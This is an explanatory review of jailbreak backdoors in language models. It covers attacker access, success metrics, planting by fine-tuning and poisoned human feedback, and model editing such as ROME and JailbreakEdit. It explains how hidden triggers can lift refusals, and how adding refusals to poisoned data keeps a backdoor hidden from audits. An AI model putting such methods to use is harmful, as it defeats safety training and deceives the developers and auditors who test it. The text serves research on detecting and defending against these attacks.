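# Jailbreak backdoors in language models: how they are planted and where each method fails

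## What a jailbreak backdoor is and what counts as success

A jailbreak backdoor is a hidden change to a language model that makes it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret word, phrase or pattern (the trigger). Without the trigger, the model still refuses such requests. The idea combines two older ones, the jailbreak and the backdoor, and both can be understood only in relation to the training that teaches a model to refuse.

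Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which gives them general knowledge but also the ability to write malicious code or abusive text. Developers try to contain this with safety alignment. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as a mix of further training on example answers and training on human preferences, meant to make the model refuse harmful prompts. The refusal normally comes in the first few words of the answer.

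A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes it as a kind of direct prompting attack. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for wording that works. To plant a backdoor, someone tampers beforehand with the training data or the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), so that a chosen trigger later sets off a chosen behaviour. Rando and Tramèr (2023) combine the two in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They compare the trigger to an administrator's override command, which the attacker can add to any request without finding a new jailbreak each time. A universal backdoor works on any harmful request, including requests on topics absent from the training that planted it.

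### One fixed output, or a fitting answer to anything

In a classical backdoor, the trigger leads to one output that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might label every review containing the trigger as positive. Success is then easy to define because nobody has to judge the quality of a label. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) measures it as the fraction of triggered inputs that receive the target label.

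A jailbreak backdoor has no fixed target output. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, define success as an answer that follows the instruction in the triggered prompt, so the right output is different for every request. This makes the backdoor harder to plant. The model has to learn not to refuse when the trigger is present, even on requests it was not trained on, and it has to keep overriding its safety training for a whole answer. When Chen and colleagues used existing editing techniques to tie a trigger to the single word "Sure", the model produced the word but often failed to give the harmful content. A universal backdoor can also require more corrupted data than a narrow one. When Rando and Tramèr planted backdoors through human feedback, one limited to a single harmful topic worked with 3% of the data corrupted, while a universal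 one needed about 5%.

The extra difficulty may not show in the success rate, because a model may already comply with many harmful requests before any tampering. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, fine-tuned four chat models towards both kinds of target, using the same five attacks for each. Before fine-tuning, the models gave a stock apology, the fixed-output target, to at most 1.25% of prompts containing a trigger, but complied with between 16% and 83% of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning, with the trigger present, they gave the apology to between 82% and 90% of prompts and complied with between 84% and 90% of harmful requests, averaged over the attacks. A high rate is therefore close to proof of a fixed-output backdoor, but much weaker evidence of a jailbreak backdoor.

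Detectors also lack a fixed target. Many older ones search for a fragment of text that pushes unrelated prompts towards one result. Yi and colleagues point out that this search assumes the result does not depend on the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern in its summary of tests of a Microsoft scanner. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. On six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies with the task, it recovered a working trigger in most cases but not all. However, six models is a small sample, and these backdoors produce insecure code rather than suppress refusals.

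### Who could plant one

A jailbreak backdoor is worth the effort when someone else will test the model and then deploy it. An openly unaligned model would fail a safety audit, as Yi and colleagues note, but a backdoored one refuses the auditor's harmful prompts and passes. An attacker who wants harmful text for private use has little need for a backdoor, because anyone who can change a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether.

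What an attacker can do depends on what they can access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the training data, the weights, an adapter, and a commercial fine-tuning interface, where a customer uploads data and sees only the resulting model's output.

An attacker who distributes altered weights has the most freedom, because they can use any planting method. This includes model editing, which requires access to the weights and directly calculates changes to a small set of them to alter one association. In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, the attacker takes a safety-aligned model whose weights are available, changes them, and either publishes the result on a model-sharing platform or offers it as an online service. Developers who download the weights can inspect them, but customers of the service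 see only text. An attacker can also use any planting method to make an adapter, a small set of additional weights that users merge into a model they already have. This requires no control over the main model's training.

An attacker who contributes training data does not modify the model directly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples however they like. The examples might be used in supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of prompts and desired answers, or earlier, in pretraining on web text. Souly and colleagues consider tampering with the public web feasible. They suggest that an attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied this less.

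The best-known result in "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" is that 250 poisoned pretraining documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. This is not a jailbreak backdoor, but the researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas compliance with harmful instructions often cannot be measured until a model has had further training. They planted their jailbreak backdoors during fine-tuning and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training.

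A preference annotator has the least control over training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between two answers to a prompt, developers train a reward model on those choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr's attacker writes some of the prompts and labels the harmful answer as the harmless one, but cannot write the answers or control the last stage of training. The attack also requires that the developer reuse the annotators' prompts in that stage and not check the labels for sabotage.

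NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to carry out in the real world because they require control over the training process. None of the cases it documents involved a jailbreak backdoor. They were attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which all kept learning from incoming data after release.

If someone did plant one, the victims would be the developer, whose product would give answers it should withhold, and anyone harmed by the use of those answers. The person typing the trigger would be the attacker, or someone the attacker had told. *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on planting backdoors by reinforcement learning with fixed scoring rules, mentions company assistants, healthcare chatbots and government services as products that could inherit a backdoor without their makers knowing.

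### What to measure

Let $Q$ be a set of $N$ harmful requests, $f$ the altered model, $f_0$ the clean model from which the attacker started, and $t$ the trigger. A judge $J$, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, returns 1 if an answer complies with the harmful request and 0 if it does not. Three rates follow:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q \in Q} J(q, f(q+t)), \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q \in Q} J(q, f(q)), \qquad F_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q \in Q} J(q, f_0(q))$$

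$A$ is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the altered model answers when the trigger is present. $F$ is the false-trigger rate, the share it answers when the trigger is absent. $F_0$ is the share the clean model answers without the trigger. The attacker wants $A$ to be high and $F$ close to $F_0$.

Stealth is how closely the backdoored model matches the clean model when the trigger is absent, both in its refusals and in its performance on ordinary tasks. Souly and colleagues also test a phrase that resembles the trigger. If that phrase unlocks the model too, the backdoor is imprecise, and ordinary users are more likely to trigger it by accident.

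Whether $A$ measures generalisation depends on the requests in $Q$. If they resemble the examples that planted the backdoor, a high $A$ may reflect little more than memorisation. A claim that the backdoor is universal needs to be tested with requests on topics those examples didn't cover. Ji and colleagues ran one such test by training on a single category of harm and measuring success across ten.

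Usability is whether a triggered answer is coherent, relevant and complete, and none of the three rates measures it. A judge may score a single enthusiastic word as compliance, and judges disagree about the same answers. Ji and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 and human raters to pick the most useful answer among those produced by rival methods. This ranks the methods but does not establish that the winning answer was complete, or even correct.

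### Why a high success rate is not enough

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to an altered model twice, once with the trigger and once without. The model answers 90 of them with the trigger and 40 without it. The attack success rate is 90% and the false-trigger rate is 40%.

The model answered 90 of the 100 requests with the trigger and 40 without it. It therefore answered between 50 and 60 requests only when the trigger was present, depending on how many it answered both times. That overlap is between 30 and 40 requests. It can't be larger than 40 because the model answered only 40 requests without the trigger, and since only 10 requests went unanswered with the trigger, at least 30 of those 40 were also answered with it.

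| Requests answered | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both times | 40 | 30 |
| Only with the trigger | 50 | 60 |
| Only without the trigger | 0 | 10 |
| Neither time | 10 | 0 |

In general, when $A$ is larger than $F$, the share lies between $A - F$ and the smaller of $A$ and $1 - F$. A tester who keeps the paired results can count it directly. Ji and colleagues measure it as the Combined Success Rate, the share of requests that draw a harmful answer with the trigger and a safe one without. The paired count still contains some noise, because a model that samples its words partly at random may answer a borderline request on one attempt and refuse it on the next.

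So the 90% includes 30 to 40 requests that the model also answered without the trigger. Whether the tampering caused those answers depends on how the clean model behaves. If the clean model answers 38 of the same 100 requests, the tampering has added only two percentage points to the rate without the trigger, and the backdoor is well hidden. If the clean model answers 5, the tampering has weakened refusals in general, and a routine audit could well detect it. The survey by Li, Liu and colleagues calls this damage safety alignment drift, a shift in behaviour that needs no trigger. A model can have both drift and a backdoor.

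Published results show how much the comparison with the clean model matters. The clean Vicuna-7B answered 39.5% of harmful requests, and the version Chen and colleagues edited answered 47.5% without the trigger, so most of the problem existed before the edit. The rate still rose by eight points, and by 16 on one of the three sets of test requests. An altered model can also be safer than the clean one when the trigger is absent. On one set of requests, the clean Qwen2.5-7B that Ji and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers 29% of the time, while their altered version did so only 7.9% of the time without the trigger. No safety auditor would object to that drop, but anyone who compared the two models could see that something had changed.

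The clearest example is Mistral-7B in the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark. The unaltered model complied with 84% of harmful requests without a trigger and 83% with one. A tester who saw only the 83% figure might report a backdoor where none existed. After the attacks, the average rates were 89% with the trigger and 58% without. This 31-point gap arose mainly because the altered models complied less often without the trigger, while compliance with the trigger rose by only about six points. Llama-2-13B shows the expected pattern for a jailbreak backdoor. Its average compliance rate stayed at about 10% without the trigger and rose from 16% to 90% with it.

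These comparisons are possible because Li, Huang and colleagues also tried the triggers on the clean models. The main tables of Chen and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues give the clean model's rate only without the trigger, so they don't show whether the trigger would have had some effect on that model. Rando and Tramèr did add their trigger to prompts for a model trained on clean data. It made no difference to how harmful the answers were, so the phrase was not simply an ordinary jailbreak.

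## How supervised fine-tuning plants a trigger, and where it leaks

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to plant a jailbreak backdoor. The attacker supplies prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and the model learns from these pairs through ordinary training. However, Rando and Tramèr found that fine-tuning alone did not produce a backdoor that carried over to new requests. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs*, found that it destroyed the model's refusals even when the trigger was absent. Other experiments at least partly contradict both findings, and the disagreement seems to stem more from the starting model and the training data than from fine-tuning itself.

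### How training ties compliance to a trigger

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the desired answer. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the desired answer, $D$ the training set and $\theta$ the model's weights. The standard loss is

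$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right]$$

and training adjusts $\theta$ to make it smaller. Nothing in this formula mentions a trigger. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, used the same loss to remove a model's refusals altogether and to plant a backdoor. Only the training examples differed.

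The fine-tuning examples make compliance depend on the trigger. Suppose the model is trained on compliant answers to harmful requests that contain the trigger, and on refusals of harmful requests that don't. If it treated both groups alike, it would give a low probability to one set of answers, and its loss would stay high. The trigger is the only reliable difference between the groups, so the model can fit both by learning to comply only when the trigger is present.

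A toy example shows what happens when the refusals are missing. Let $w$ be the model's general readiness to comply with a harmful request, and $v$ the extra readiness that the trigger adds. The probability of compliance is $\sigma(w)$ without the trigger and $\sigma(w+v)$ with it, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Initially $w=-4$ and $v=0$, so the model complies about 2% of the time either way. Fine-tuning then uses only compliant answers to requests with the trigger. The loss depends on the sum $w+v$, so plain gradient descent raises both numbers by the same amount. When the sum reaches 4, the model complies 98% of the time with the trigger, but $w$ has risen to 0, so it also complies half the time without it.

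Refusals of requests without the trigger push $w$ back down and do not change $v$, so training on both kinds of example can end with $w=-4$ and $v=8$, which gives 98% compliance with the trigger and 2% without. A real model has billions of weights, and the two effects may not be equally split. But if the training set never shows how to treat a harmful request without the trigger, the loss still does not penalise a model that stops refusing.

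However, contrast doesn't determine whether the backdoor works on new topics. If all the harmful examples concerned fraud, a model could learn to comply with triggered requests about fraud and refuse everything else. It would fit the training set perfectly, but because it had memorised the topic, the attack success rate would be lower on others. Separately, fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals in general, which raises the false-trigger rate.

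### Refusals weaken even without an attacker

Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safety in general by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, with no trigger. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, raised it to 12.1% and 23.9%, respectively. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

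When a backdoored model answers more harmful requests without the trigger than the original model did, some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself. A fairer test of stealth compares the backdoored model with one fine-tuned only on harmless data, as Kong and colleagues later did.

Openly harmful training data did far more damage. With 100 harmful examples, the rate reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so compliance had spread well beyond the requests in the training set. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes only relatively shallow changes to a model.

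They also added refusals to the 100 harmful examples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a safety measure, and the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the harmful examples also carried a trigger, the rate was 63.3% with the trigger and only 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%. The trigger seems to have helped the model keep its refusals, possibly because without one the training data is contradictory, with some harmful requests answered and others refused for no apparent reason. This was a small demonstration on one model, but it contained the main elements of the later dispute about leakage.

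### Whether the backdoor reaches new requests

Rando and Tramèr found evidence in a control experiment that supervised fine-tuning generalises poorly. Their main attack poisoned human feedback and then ran the full RLHF process. To find out which stage made the backdoor universal, they used supervised fine-tuning alone to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models on the datasets with which that attack had succeeded, where 5% and 10% of the conversations were poisoned. They then used a reward model trained on clean data to score the answers to test prompts with and without the trigger. The fine-tuned models showed no universal backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics, so Rando and Tramèr concluded that reinforcement learning was responsible for the generalisation.

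The starting model may explain this result. Rando and Tramèr began with a pretrained LLaMA-2, which had not yet learned to refuse, rather than a finished chat model. Fine-tuning on their data had to teach it both to refuse and to make an exception for the trigger. They also found that reinforcement learning on clean data made answers much more harmless than fine-tuning did. The models in the control were therefore less safe to begin with, and the trigger had less refusal to remove. A shortage of poisoned data is an unlikely explanation, because 10% of their dataset was 4,253 conversations, far more than the 100 harmful examples in Qi and colleagues' demonstration.

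The poisoned answers were probably weaker too. Because Rando and Tramèr's attacker can relabel answers but not write them, the model was fine-tuned to give whichever answer the original annotator had liked less. In some pairs, that answer may have been only slightly more harmful than the other. Someone fine-tuning a model on their own dataset can normally choose the answers freely, so the attacker in this control experiment is more limited than supervised fine-tuning allows.

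Finally, the control used reward scores instead of an attack success rate. The scores measure how harmful the answers are with and without the trigger, but not what share of requests the model answered, so the result is hard to compare with later ones.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models, all of which had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They tested the models on 300 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and 50 from another collection, TDC 2023. None of the test requests appeared in the training data. Depending on the model and trigger, 72% to 99% of the triggered AdvBench requests and 64% to 94% of the triggered TDC requests drew a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4. The TDC figures, which are somewhat lower in most cases, are the better test of generalisation because the harmful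 training requests came from AdvBench.

The results of these experiments may differ because a chat model already refuses requests on many topics, so fine-tuning may only need to teach it to stop refusing when the trigger appears. A pretrained model has no such refusals to switch off and might have to learn compliance topic by topic. Training both kinds of model on the same poisoned data would test this conjecture directly.

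The contrary evidence doesn't fully establish a universal backdoor either. AdvBench covers broad areas such as crime, threats and discrimination, so a test request may concern the same topic as one in the training set. The 63.3% that Qi and colleagues measured across 11 categories of prohibited use is lower but more informative. Ji and colleagues also report weak results for a fine-tuned baseline, which they compared with their own reinforcement-learning method. Supervised fine-tuning on an aligned model can clearly produce a backdoor that works on new requests, but the evidence that it works equally well on entirely new kinds of harm is weaker.

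### Whether refusals survive without the trigger

Kong and colleagues reproduced five published fine-tuning attacks, which differ mainly in their triggers, on four chat models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B and InternLM-3-8B. They measured success with a rule-based check for refusal phrases and with GPT-4o as a judge of meaning. By the rule-based check, the attacked models answered between 79% and 93% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with between 2% and 9% for the same models fine-tuned on clean data. GPT-4o gave lower figures for the attacked models, between 61% and 74%, but the pattern was the same.

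Adding the trigger made little difference because these models had generally stopped refusing harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o judged one attack successful 72.5% of the time without the trigger and 65% with it. The success rate without the trigger exceeded 70% even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned. Kong and colleagues attributed the loss of refusals to the openly harmful questions and answers in the training data.

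Another experiment in the same paper points to a narrower cause. Kong and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the training data and repeated the five attacks on two of the models. The table below shows the range, across the five attacks, of the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Model and judge | No refusals added: without trigger | No refusals added: with trigger | Refusals added: without trigger | Refusals added: with trigger |
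|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, rules | 87–93 | 85–93 | 1–8 | 59–91 |
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o | 66–73 | 64–75 | 0–5 | 52–67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, rules | 86–92 | 86–93 | 1–10 | 73–89 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o | 63–73 | 65–77 | 1–8 | 62–70 |

Kong and colleagues present this as a test of safety training as a defence, and they comment on the modest fall in attack success. The rate without the trigger fell much more, from around 90% to 10% or less by the rule-based check. That is roughly the level of the clean models, even though the harmful answers were still in the training data. Harmful answers therefore erode refusals when nothing in the training data counteracts them, but they don't always do so. This is the strongest evidence on the question because the attacks, models and judges stayed the same.

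Mixing refusals into customers' fine-tuning data can therefore help an attacker, although it is a sensible precaution that Qi and colleagues recommended exploring. The refusals limit the damage from harmful examples that have no trigger, but when the examples carry one, the refusals supply the missing contrast between prompts with and without the trigger and make the backdoor harder to notice.

#### Cleaner backdoors in other experiments

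Cao and colleagues had reported well-hidden backdoors two years earlier. Their training data included refusals, and their backdoored models refused between 91% and 100% of AdvBench requests without the trigger. They also trained the three models without any trigger or refusals. Models trained only on harmful examples complied with 94% to 100% of AdvBench requests, and models trained on both harmful examples and harmless conversations complied with 99.7% to 100%. So a model needs examples of refusal, not just ordinary data, to keep refusing when the trigger is absent.

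Even with refusals in the training data, some leakage remained. On the 50 TDC requests, the original Llama-2 models refused 98% of the time, but the backdoored versions refused 68% to 92% of the time without the trigger. The refusals in the training data came from AdvBench, as did the main test requests, so the AdvBench figures may overstate how well refusals survive on other requests.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, refused more often after it was backdoored. The original refused about 85% of the requests, and the backdoored versions refused all of them without the trigger. The backdoors also slightly reduced ordinary ability. On MT-Bench, which rates general answers from 1 to 10, Cao and colleagues measured drops of 0.45 to 0.6 points for one set of backdoored models.

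More recent measurements also suggest that fine-tuned backdoors can be clean. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reproduced several earlier attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them with 208 AdvBench requests. A language model judged the answers, with instructions to count only those that gave detailed harmful content. A conventional fine-tuned backdoor had an attack success rate of 95.2% and a false-trigger rate of 3.4%. The backdoor of Cao and colleagues had rates of 97.1% and 1.4%. Without a trigger, the unaltered model answered none of the requests. For at least 91.8% of the requests, therefore, the conventionally backdoored model gave a harmful answer only when the trigger was present.

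JailbreakLoRA, an attack that plants its backdoor in an adapter, failed severely in the same set of tests. It is designed to balance the jailbreak against good performance on ordinary tasks, and Zhang and colleagues tested two variants that handle conflicts between these aims differently. One answered 97.6% of requests with the trigger and 98.1% without it, so at most 1.9% of requests could have needed the trigger. The other answered 42.3% with the trigger and 53.4% without it.

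#### What separates the leaky cases from the clean ones

The use of an adapter does not explain the leakage. Cao and colleagues also trained adapters for their Llama-2 models, as did Li and colleagues for the five attacks in the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark. The choice of model does not explain it either. Kong and colleagues saw refusals collapse on all four of their models, and Zhang and colleagues got similar results on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, where the false-trigger rate was 2.4% for the conventional backdoor and 97.1% for the leaky JailbreakLoRA variant.

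Refusals in the training data fit the pattern better. Zhang and colleagues say the conventional backdoor trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent, but their description of JailbreakLoRA mentions no such training. This could account for the difference, though they did not test it by adding refusals to JailbreakLoRA's training data. The 98.1% comes from their reproduction of the attack, so it may not match what its inventors would get with their own models and data.

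It is harder to resolve a discrepancy in how often backdoored models answer harmful requests without the trigger. Kong and colleagues say that they followed the *BackdoorLLM* setup, and both groups ran the same five attacks on Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues found that the backdoored models answered between 32% and 38% of these requests, against 34% for the original model. Kong and colleagues found 87% to 93%, against 9% for their clean fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues describe training on the original instructions with both the correct and the altered answers. If the correct answers to harmful instructions were refusals, the two groups used different training mixtures and their results would be expected to differ, but the description does not explicitly say that they were refusals.

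*BackdoorLLM* also reported some leakage. Without the trigger, Llama-2-7B answered 21% of harmful requests before the attacks and an average of 33% afterwards. Llama-2-13B showed no such rise. Contrast in the training data may prevent a collapse but still leave a smaller leak that varies between models.

A model can also learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied this in adapters for a small classifier that flags attempts to manipulate another model through its prompt. The backdoor made the classifier give a wrong label, so it was not a jailbreak backdoor. The trigger was a phrase citing one technical standard. After training, the backdoor activated on 96% of inputs that cited any document in the same series, but on only 17% of inputs with similar citations from other organisations. With a different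 base model, the phrase's common first word became the trigger, and the backdoor activated on about 90% of inputs beginning with it. If a jailbreak backdoor behaved like this, a test that simply left out the intended trigger might not detect the broader one.

#### When the trigger does nothing

Fine-tuning can also fail by leaving refusals intact when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues successfully planted a conventional backdoor in two other models, but on Gemma4-12B it succeeded on only 1.4% of triggered requests, less than its false-trigger rate of 3.4%. Cao and colleagues' backdoor reached 22.0% on the same model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety training may be harder to alter with these methods, and that its architecture or tokenizer may also play a part, but they did not test these explanations.

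Supervised fine-tuning can still plant a backdoor in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues' own backdoor, which also relies on supervised fine-tuning, succeeded on 95.7% of triggered requests to the same model. The failure is therefore specific to particular attacks on a particular model. It also shows that results from Llama alone may not generalize, because an attack can look almost perfect on one model family and have no effect on another.

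### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the dataset or a certain number of examples. Large datasets offer protection only if the share matters, because the attacker then has to contribute more examples as the dataset grows.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate mattered more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training. With 3% of the data poisoned, one pass of reinforcement learning did not plant a universal backdoor, but two passes did. This backdoor was still weaker than one planted with 5% in a single pass, even though two passes at 3% expose the model to more poisoned prompts in total.

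That experiment can't separate the two quantities cleanly. The second pass repeated the same prompts, and a repeated prompt may teach a model less than a new one. The dataset size was also fixed, so a higher share always meant more distinct examples. The result may not hold for supervised fine-tuning either, because it comes from RLHF, where a poisoned prompt affects the language model only through the reward model's scores.

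Souly and colleagues addressed the question directly by changing the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed. They tested three behaviours:

- **Producing gibberish after a trigger**, in models that they pretrained from scratch.
- **Switching from English to German**, in a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model whose pretraining they resumed, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning.
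- **Complying with harmful requests**, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning.

In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. If the attack's success had depended mainly on this share, the attack should have become much weaker as the models and their datasets grew.

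The fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on jailbreak backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples and ran each combination of clean and poisoned data five times. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger or contained only a similar phrase. They did about as well on standard tests of ability as models fine-tuned without poisoned data.

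A plausible reason is that harmless examples rarely contradict the backdoor. Training on ordinary questions without the trigger does little to change how the model responds when the trigger appears, so adding more of them does not undo what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data. In their language-switching experiments, attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were included in the same update.

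In the jailbreak experiments, however, Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The clean data they increased a hundredfold was all harmless instructions. The result therefore shows that harmless data does not dilute a jailbreak backdoor, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer added far more refusals while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Including those refusals may also help explain why these backdoors leaked so little.

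The evidence on model size is narrower still. Souly and colleagues varied size systematically only for gibberish, a simple behaviour that does not have to overcome safety training, and they note that more complex behaviours may require more data. Results from Lelle's classifier also suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed can depend on the model. With 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor was almost absent at 10 poisoned examples and reliable at 25, while a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model needed no more than 15. The number needed therefore stays nearly constant as harmless data grows, but no single number applies to every behaviour and model.

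## How model editing plants a trigger, and why the answer turns back into a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning plants a backdoor gradually, over many training examples. Model editing skips the training, because the attacker calculates directly how a small set of weights should change. Chen and colleagues edited a 7-billion-parameter model in about 16 seconds. But researchers developed editing to change single facts, which requires getting only a word or two right, while a jailbreak backdoor has to last for a whole answer. Edited models often begin by agreeing to a harmful request and then refuse it, a failure that researchers call safety fallback.

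### Editing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model stores facts. One of their examples is the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They gave GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, a prompt about the tower's location and recorded the model's internal states. They then repeated the prompt with random noise added to the tower's name, which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. If the right answer became more likely again, that state had helped recall the fact.

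Each layer of a transformer language model consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 factual statements and found that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers strongly affected whether the model recalled the fact, especially at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these networks retrieve stored facts about the subject.

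They therefore treated one of the network's weight matrices as a memory of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that the network computes when it reads "Space Needle". Multiplying the key by the matrix gives the value, another list of numbers, which carries properties of the tower such as its location. The matrix holds a great many of these pairs at once. To move the tower to Paris, an editor has to change the value for one key and disturb the others as little as possible. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), states this as

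$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix. The columns of $K$ are the keys already in memory and the columns of $V$ are their values, so $\|\hat W K - V\|$ measures how badly the edited matrix reproduces the old memories. The key for the Space Needle is $k_*$, and $v_*$ is a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The condition on the right forces the new fact to hold exactly.

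The problem has an exact solution, so no training is necessary once $k_*$ and $v_*$ are known:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$W$ is the original matrix, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the model currently returns. $C = KK^\top$ summarises the existing keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by

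$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle. If it is 0.02 for another key, that key's value shifts by only 2% as much, and if it is zero, the value doesn't change. Edits can therefore be very selective, which makes them attractive for backdoors. If the trigger's key has little in common with the keys of ordinary text, prompts without the trigger should be almost unaffected.

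ROME worked well on facts. Meng and colleagues used it to insert thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, the model rated the false fact as more likely than the true one in 100% of tests, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model rated the true fact as more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. The new fact also carried over into longer text. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model wrote that he had worked with a physician and invented a vaccine.

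ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can handle large batches of edits, as *Circuit-Diff* (2026) explains. Neither method had to counteract training meant to preserve the original answer, since GPT-2 XL had not been specifically trained to keep saying that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

### From facts to triggers

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the backdoor as a false fact, with the trigger as the subject and the attacker's chosen output in place of the tower's new location. The analogy is imperfect because a trigger can appear in any text, and the numbers that represent it inside the model vary with the words around it. A single key would not cover all these cases, so *BadEdit* combines several examples. It also reinforces the correct behaviour on the same examples without the trigger.

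BadEdit planted a backdoor in GPT-2 XL with 15 examples and two minutes of computing, while fine-tuning the same model on the full dataset took more than two hours. The edited model gave the attacker's label to almost every triggered input in two classification tasks. A more open-ended backdoor, meant to make the model express a negative opinion on whatever topic came up, worked about 96% of the time.

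However, BadEdit's success is weak evidence that model editing can plant a jailbreak backdoor. Its targets were a label, a particular wrong fact or a negative tone, and its two test models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, had no safety training to overcome. *MEGen* (2024) extended editing to longer generated text, but the dangerous information in its triggered answers was preset, whereas a jailbreak backdoor needs a different answer for each request.

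Chen and colleagues' method, JailbreakEdit, targets safety-trained chat models. It changes the weights as ROME does. An adapted version of ROME ties the trigger to one agreeable word, whereas JailbreakEdit ties it to an internal state from which the model might begin its reply in any of several agreeable ways, depending on the request. The researchers hope this state represents acceptance in general, so that the model goes on to give the requested content as well.

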